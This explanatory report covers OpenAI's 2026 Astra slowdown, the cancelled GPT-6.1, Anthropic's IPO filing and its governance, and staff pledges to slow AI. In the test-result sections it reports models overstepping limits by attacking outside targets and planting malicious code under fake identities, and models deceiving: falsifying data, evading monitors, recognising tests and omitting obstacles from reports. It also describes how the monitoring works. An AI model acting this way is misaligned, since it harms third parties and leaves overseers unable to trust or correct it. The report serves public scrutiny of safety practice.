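| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol |

### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with very large-scale harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model rated High makes an existing danger of that kind significantly worse, while one rated Critical creates a new kind of danger.

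In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working attacks on them, without human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Hardened software has extra defences, as modern web browsers do. The definition doesn't say how many systems count as "many", so the people who apply it have a lot of discretion.

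OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance the score on each that counts as a warning sign. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower tests by human experts before it decides which level the model has reached. The group has little independent power, because the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decision, but under the framework nobody outside the company can.

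In April 2025, OpenAI wrote a rule about halting development of a Critical model, but it hadn't yet specified the safeguards that would end the halt. It expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising the update. It therefore had to design the safeguards when it probably already had a Critical model.

### What stopped, and for how long

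According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

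That was less than a halt, but OpenAI could reply that the rule applies to models that have reached Critical, and that on 7 August it had only failed to rule this out. By the time it confirmed the level on 1 September, it had the safeguards and was almost ready to release the model. This reading fits the text, but it gives the framework's strictest rule very little effect, because a company that takes three and a half weeks to confirm a finding can write its safeguards in the meantime and never have to stop.

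The two-week pause was a separate measure. OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after it had ended, and gave no dates for it. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face attack and covered some of Astra's training, so it may have begun before the warning about Astra.

The order of events matters for judging whether the framework caused the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Three weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training in response to the attack. If the later account is right, an accident stopped the training, and the framework's threshold only added restrictions afterwards.

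The longest delay OpenAI described was to its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted this run on 28 August, once it had new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back probably did little to delay GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released six days after the restart and 27 days after the first warning.

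### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays", but it gave a figure only for monitoring. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. The 20% applies only to monitored runs, not to all of OpenAI's computing, and it varies a lot between kinds of run.

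The monitoring is expensive because it has several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this rule existed, on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alarm.

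Suppose a lab spends $50 million a month on running models in training and tests, and has to monitor $30 million worth of those runs. If monitoring adds 20% to their cost, the lab pays an extra $6 million a month, or $72 million a year. A two-week pause that left 50,000 chips idle, at $2 an hour each, would waste 50,000 × 336 hours × $2, or $33.6 million. Although the pause would get most of the press coverage, the monitoring would cost more in less than six months.

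The real balance could be quite different. A lab can reduce the cost of a pause by giving idle chips other work, but it also loses sales if the model launches late. If the model would have brought in an extra $50 million a week, a three-week delay would cost $150 million, more than the pause and a year of monitoring combined.

Some safety work is cheap by comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one part of the company's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $400,000. This estimate excludes the cost of running the attacking models, but even several times that amount would be a poor reason for a frontier lab to skip the search.

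OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused task and continue it, but the task stops for a developer using the API, OpenAI's interface for other companies' software.

### The evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's experts tested Astra's hacking ability by giving it the source code of a widely used browser and no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack that used previously unknown flaws. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

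Irregular, the contractor whose mistake had left Anthropic's models online, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this result, and the vagueness of "many", to argue that Astra was only High, but it chose the stricter label, which required more safeguards.

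The system card also compares how the two models behaved. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the tests in the last two rows, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get round a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% | Better |
| Attacked a decoy system planted near a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% | Better |
| Caused unintended harm in a simulated workplace, with the default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% | Better |
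| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases | Better |
| Showed awareness of being in a test, in the same coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% | Worse |
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% | Worse |
| Length of maths problem it could solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | Worse |

The improvements in the last two rows are bad for safety because OpenAI's monitors depend partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning, and has more control over what it does write, gives the monitors less useful information. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The institute didn't test evasion directly, and it warned that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training.

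The institute also put Astra in simulated hacking contests where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, much as in the real break-ins. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it used fake identities to get malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but customers often forget to forbid things they assume nobody would do.

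This result is hard to reconcile with the 0% in the decoy test. One explanation is that the decoy test covered only two planted systems, and good behaviour there didn't carry over to other opportunities to misbehave. Astra's reasoning also often mentioned that the institute's contests might be simulations, so it may have been less careful than it would be in reality. The institute couldn't tell how much this affected the result. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a fuller warning to the system card that a test without failures doesn't show a model is reliable in other situations.

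Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days with the model. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

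OpenAI argued for releasing Astra because it behaves better than its predecessor, which matters more than how easy it is to monitor. Those priorities are sensible, but the evidence of better behaviour comes from tests that the model increasingly recognises as tests. OpenAI tried to correct for this by excluding coding tasks in which either model mentioned being in a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer.

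The evidence on deliberate misuse was stronger, because OpenAI gave ordinary users and vetted defenders different versions of Astra. The version for ordinary users completed only 2.4% of test requests to write a working demonstration of an attack. The version for vetted defenders, who could apply for access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, completed 92%. Defenders need such demonstrations to find out which flaws are urgent.

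### Why GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected a major improvement, especially in its ability to work without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

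Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 had scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI had just accepted weaker monitoring for GPT-6 on the grounds that the model behaved better, an argument it couldn't make for GPT-6.1.

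Outsiders can't look up how far GPT-6.1 fell short, because OpenAI publishes system cards for the models it releases and it cancelled this one. The Preparedness Framework sets no limit on how often a model may deceive people, so the cancellation was a matter of judgement. It was arguably a more impressive decision than the August slowdown because no published rule clearly required it.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had planned. MacRumors (2026) reported that by 23 November a version of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was reaching paying users in ChatGPT's main chat window. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an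 obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It seems that a new model can pass without behaving better than the last one, as long as it isn't clearly worse.

Monitoring kept getting harder. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests. In September OpenAI had promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned. It didn't say what the limit was, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.2 came to it.

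### Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos

Anthropic had faced a similar choice with its Mythos models and gave them to far fewer people. In August, MacRumors reported that only selected companies, including Apple, could use Mythos, because a model that finds flaws in software can also exploit them. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the two launches. OpenAI also began with selected organisations, but after a few days it opened Astra to paying users and developers, relying on safeguards to keep the model's most dangerous capabilities out of reach.

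Attackers can try many times to get past those safeguards. On a set of prompts designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The true risk is lower, because these tests left out the filters around the model, and four outside companies that attacked the full system found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Still, the main advantage of Anthropic's approach is that attackers who can't get an account can't make any attempts.

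The main disadvantage of Anthropic's approach is that its list may never include hospitals or small software projects, which attackers also target. OpenAI gives such organisations a limited version of the model and a way to apply for more. Starting narrow still seems better for a model that can write new attacks on browsers, provided the list grows as defenders fix the flaws the model finds. OpenAI's head start of a few days was too short for most defenders to fix much.

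### Caution, self-judgement and publicity

The slowdown is decent evidence that the Preparedness Framework affects what OpenAI does. The company had defined the danger level more than a year earlier, announced that it might have reached that level within a day of finding out, and changed its security, access rules and schedule. It also acted without waiting for its closest rival, Anthropic, which had argued days earlier that it had no need for a slowdown because its safeguards were already strong, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI justified the release by its safeguards, so it didn't need its competitor clause.

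The episode is much weaker evidence that the framework could stop a model for long. The pause in training on models meant for release lasted two weeks, and the largest run had resumed before the end of August. OpenAI decided what to pause, which safeguards were sufficient, and when to resume. Outside testers could report problems but not block the launch, and several said they had too little time. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 and for earlier pauses, including a halt to training that the Guardian reported on 27 September, but he still worries that a private company makes these decisions alone. The same people could have decided differently, and the public might never have heard of GPT-6.1's faults.

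A cynic could add that calling a model too dangerous to release yet is also good advertising, because it implies that the model is powerful. OpenAI gave the news of the August slowdown to a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Four weeks later it launched the same model with the slogan quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) OpenAI also said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models.

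But investors don't all seem to welcome such warnings. Some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about catastrophe, while another found the company's warnings credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Publicity also can't explain everything that OpenAI published. Its launch-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's own monitors, which could discourage customers from giving the model access to their files. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is even harder to explain as advertising, since OpenAI gave up a finished product and said publicly that the model had been deceptive.

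## What Anthropic and OpenAI tell investors, and what power investors get

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and a few existing shareholders had sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had also been preparing to list but postponed, giving safety work as a reason. To sell its shares, Anthropic had to disclose its risks, its spending, and who can overrule whom in one legal document.

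### Why a share filing differs from a blog post

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, called Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form must describe the material risks to the business, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

If the statement contains a material falsehood, or omits something investors needed to know to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that managed the sale, who can defend themselves by showing that they checked the facts with reasonable care. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If they fell to $53 because of something it had wrongly left out, each buyer could claim up to $30 a share, and claims on all of the roughly 980 million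 shares sold would come to about $29 billion.

Investors can also sue over a misleading blog post, but they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Someone who relied on a system card but owns no shares can't sue as an investor and would need another legal basis, such as consumer protection law.

These rules encourage companies to warn about everything, because leaving out a risk can be very expensive and adding one costs almost nothing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. By contrast, Anthropic's website announcement of the filing (Anthropic, 2026) gave only the basic facts of the planned sale and referred readers to the prospectus, the part of the filing written for buyers.

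Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. The filing is still more reliable than a blog post because of the consequences Anthropic could face for a false statement in it.

### What Anthropic tells investors about the danger

Anthropic warns in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It says models that are misaligned or try to preserve themselves could cause serious harm by acting "at scale without human intervention". It also says that Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant flaws in the next model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1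 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

The table compares some of these warnings with what the company and its chief executive have said elsewhere.

| Subject | What investors read | What Anthropic or Amodei said elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | AI could pose "existential risks" | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% |
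| Detecting misalignment | Anthropic's ability to measure it "may decline", because models have become better at hiding their aims | It is "very unlikely" that Anthropic has missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour (August risk report) |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration | The remaining promises to delay apply only to models past this threshold (safety policy) |
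| Slowing down | Anthropic won't do it alone, on Mowshowitz's reading | The whole frontier needs pacing (Amodei's essays) |

Amodei's public estimate of the risk of extinction is far more alarming than the filing's wording. The filing's "could" covers anything from a one-in-a-million to a one-in-five chance, and Anthropic uses similar language for ordinary business problems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot", and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. That criticism seems at odds with a risk section more than four times as long as Meta's, but readers can easily miss the worst risk in a very long list.

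The filing is more pessimistic about misalignment than the risk report. They don't contradict each other, since the risk report assesses present models and the filing warns about future ones, but they leave readers with different impressions. METR's reviewers were closer to the filing's view when they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic added the warning about AI research in an amendment a week after its original filing of 26 October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself require Anthropic to delay anything, because that duty also depends on what its rivals are doing. Still, the news that Anthropic might be about to cross it matters to everyone, and the company put it in the risk factors of a share sale, where few people outside finance would look.

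Mowshowitz also found that the business plan depends on this kind of progress. He describes the plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Under Anthropic's safety policy, dramatic acceleration of AI research calls for the strongest protections the company recommends to the industry. Investors therefore learn that Anthropic has a commercial need to reach a threshold it considers exceptionally dangerous.

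Anthropic is less direct about giving up revenue for safety. On the cover of its filing, it tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Amodei has readily listed such sacrifices in other settings.

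The most concrete example in the filing is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns investors that customers may postpone purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts however the case ends.

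Amodei was more cheerful in Anthropic's video for prospective buyers. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that he told them "we can create an age of miracles" if the company does this right, and that it must manage the risks carefully and run a viable business.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it was a year earlier. The January to March figures below are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

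| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | $1.7 billion loss | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, emphasises the slowdown and the return to a loss. Growth was still 47% in the quarter, which would be high for most companies even over a year. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than under long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

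Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is a poor measure of how its business performed. The company had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when its rising value made those notes more valuable. By Mowshowitz's account, its cash flow for the half was positive, at $3.9 billion, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

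Anthropic's spending commitments put more pressure on it than its losses do. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. A long pause would cut Anthropic's revenue, but it would presumably still owe most of this money.

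The share price adds to the pressure. At $83 a share, the market valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion at its last private funding round in May, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if the company keeps growing fast. Some of the buyers are individual investors, for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

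### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A. The main sources of power are two individual shares with no right to profit.

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls | How that power can end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class T, one share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No expiry date; founders and employees can together overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
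| Class F, one share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| Class A | The public, founders and others | The other 49.9% | A holder can sell |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on certain limited matters | |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, unless the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

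Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted directors who would balance profit and public benefit when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The trust is set up so that trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), they serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat is empty. Anthropic says the trust brings together several fields, including AI safety, but none of the four became known for AI safety work. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

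The trust's right to choose a majority of the board is useful only if the trust exercises it. Shortly before the listing, the trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one of them vacant. If the board had split three to three, the chief executive would have had the tie-breaking vote.

Outsiders have doubted the trust's independence for years. In 2023 its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" for investors, and the required majority was to grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic hadn't publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust agreement still wasn't public in October 2026, so outsiders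 couldn't check its exact terms.

The listing has changed who could use such a failsafe. If the rule still exists and counts ordinary votes, public shareholders, with 49.9% of the vote, couldn't reach a supermajority without the founders. Investors are therefore less of a threat to the trust than they were, and its survival depends more on the founders.

The founders' extra votes are new, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which also reported that the company wanted to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues and however much stock the founders give away. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder could give away 98% and still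 have a say over the controlling vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The pledge reduces how much a founder gains personally from a rushed release. But a founder who keeps 20% of a $20 billion stake still has $4 billion that depends on the share price, and one who wants to fund good causes may also care about the value of the other $16 billion.

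### If shareholders oppose a delay

Suppose Anthropic holds back a finished model for ten weeks to fix a safety problem, and the model would have raised its revenue by 10%. At third-quarter revenue of $1.3 billion a week, the delay would cost $130 million a week in sales, or $1.3 billion in total.

Shareholders might object to delaying a release even if they take the danger seriously, because they can't lose more than they paid for their shares. Suppose releasing on time would make the shares worth 5% more but add a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company. An investor who paid $83 would expect to gain about $4.15 from the release and lose less than $1 from the added risk. The catastrophe could also kill people who own no shares, but the investor's calculation doesn't include that harm.

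The shareholders can't vote on the delay, because executives and the board decide release dates. They could try to replace the directors, but the trust elects a majority of the board without their vote. For the other seats, the founders' candidates would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share went against them. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders generally can't affect any vote "regardless of how they vote".

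The exception is when a majority of the founders can't agree how to use the Class F share. Its votes then follow the split among Class A holders. If 70% of Class A votes backed rebel candidates, those candidates would win 70% of the total vote but still get only a minority of the board seats.

If the trust sided with the shareholders, it could end the delay by replacing its directors, and the new majority could order the release or dismiss the chief executive. The trust could also insist on a longer delay than Amodei wanted. In either case, the founders would need the employees' help to overrule the trust, which gives Anthropic's staff a power that very few workers have. But staff also own shares, so they might not vote for caution.

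The shareholders could sue next, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law protects directors of such companies when they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A ten-week safety delay would easily qualify. To challenge how the directors balanced profit and purpose, shareholders in a listed company need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the IPO price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, a stake most savers couldn't afford but a pension fund easily could. People who own no shares can't bring such a case, though the law requires directors to consider them.

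Finally, shareholders can sell. With its existing cash and IPO proceeds, Anthropic could survive a low share price for a while. A low price would be a bigger problem if the company had to raise more money to meet its $895 billion of commitments, or if staff paid partly in shares began to leave. Investors therefore have little power over a single release, but quite a lot over whether Anthropic can afford to keep delaying releases. In the first real case, the training delay in November, Anthropic's shares rose.

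### OpenAI's foundation and its postponed share sale

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. It initially owned about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft owned.

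The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring, because they supervise charities in their states. They agreed not to object on several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance. Because the two boards began with nearly the same members, the foundation had to ensure within a year that at least two of its directors, including the safety committee's chair, didn't also sit on the company's board.

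In the example of the ten-week delay, OpenAI's directors would have a clearer duty than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors must weigh the lost $1.3 billion against safety, while OpenAI's must ignore the loss. State officials can also enforce OpenAI's agreement with them. But the same few people dominate the boards of both OpenAI's foundation and the company, and the foundation owns a stake whose value depends on the company's success. Anthropic's trust has no such stake, but it isn't backed by an agreement with a state.

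Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but did not conclude that this structure had resolved the conflict between profit and mission. The article came out in June, before the details of the founders' share were public. A critic quoted in the article worried that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen their agreement if its structure put off IPO buyers.

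In September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He called an IPO at that point ill-advised and said the company had a lot to do first, including the safety and alignment work now needed (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Public fear of AI had risen sharply in the days before he spoke (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

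This reason is believable, because an IPO takes up much of executives' time and shareholders who have just bought in expect growth. OpenAI also gave up something by waiting, since Anthropic raised its record sum two months later. But OpenAI had less noble reasons to wait too. It was facing dozens of lawsuits over ChatGPT and questions about its agents' break-ins, and it would have had to describe all of this to investors under threat of further lawsuits. Altman told Fortune that the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

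The postponement also delays disclosure to the public. A company can keep a draft S-1 confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investment guide. While OpenAI waits, outsiders have no prospectus showing its audited accounts, its spending commitments and the risks it faces.

### Whether founder control protects safety

The argument for founder control is that a frontier lab will sometimes need to make an expensive decision quickly, and ordinary shareholders would often vote against it. In the filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The founders' record gives the argument some support, since they refused the Pentagon's terms despite serious consequences for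 the company and delayed a training run within days of going public.

Investors also knew what voting rights they were buying. In 2025, 41% of US IPOs had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, which found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. This doesn't show that founder control causes good returns, because the most promising companies can demand the terms they want. But it is hard to argue that Anthropic denied its investors votes they had reason to expect.

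The case against this structure is that it protects the founders' decisions whether or not they are careful. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that it concentrates authority over safety and acceptable uses in a small group. In February, the same founders replaced Anthropic's promise to pause. Pension funds that wanted the old promise back would lose a vote by 50.1% to 49.9%, as would investors who wanted a faster release. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, which would leave little to restrain the founders.

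The critics are right about accountability, but giving ordinary shareholders more votes would be a poor remedy. Shareholders gain from speed and bear little of the harm it does to others, so Anthropic might well be more reckless if every share carried one vote. A stronger trust would make more sense, and so would an outside body with the power to enforce the company's purpose. The attorneys general have some of that power over OpenAI.

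For now, the founders and the trust can restrain each other. Once fewer than three founders remain, the trust will still choose most of the board, and public shareholders will elect the rest. By then the founders may have little say in the company, and Anthropic's caution will depend mainly on five trustees chosen only by other trustees.

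## Staff warnings and the 2026 pledges to slow down

Investors have little power over how fast a frontier lab moves, and most of them would gain from speed. Employees know more about what happens inside the labs, and some have been more willing to object. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a petition for slower AI development. By the end of September, several of their chief executives had endorsed a slowdown, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House that doesn't require them to slow down.

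### From exit agreements to a petition

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, expecting to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The threat of losing shares could still have kept people quiet. OpenAI then released former staff from the agreements.

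The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies to stop banning criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. California's SB 53 has since made some of these requests law.

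The 2024 letter was about the freedom to speak. In July 2026, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing alone, which is the problem in the two-company game. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared a coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

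The petition is evidence that many people with inside knowledge find the pace dangerous, since many of them presumably own shares in the companies they want to slow down. It is poor evidence of a staff revolt against management, because the signers asked more of the US government than of their employers, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described a surge of public attention to AI risk that month. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and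 that it slows down when necessary. The company had just cancelled GPT-6.1, which lends its reply some support, but Robinson had seen far more of how it makes such decisions than outsiders have.

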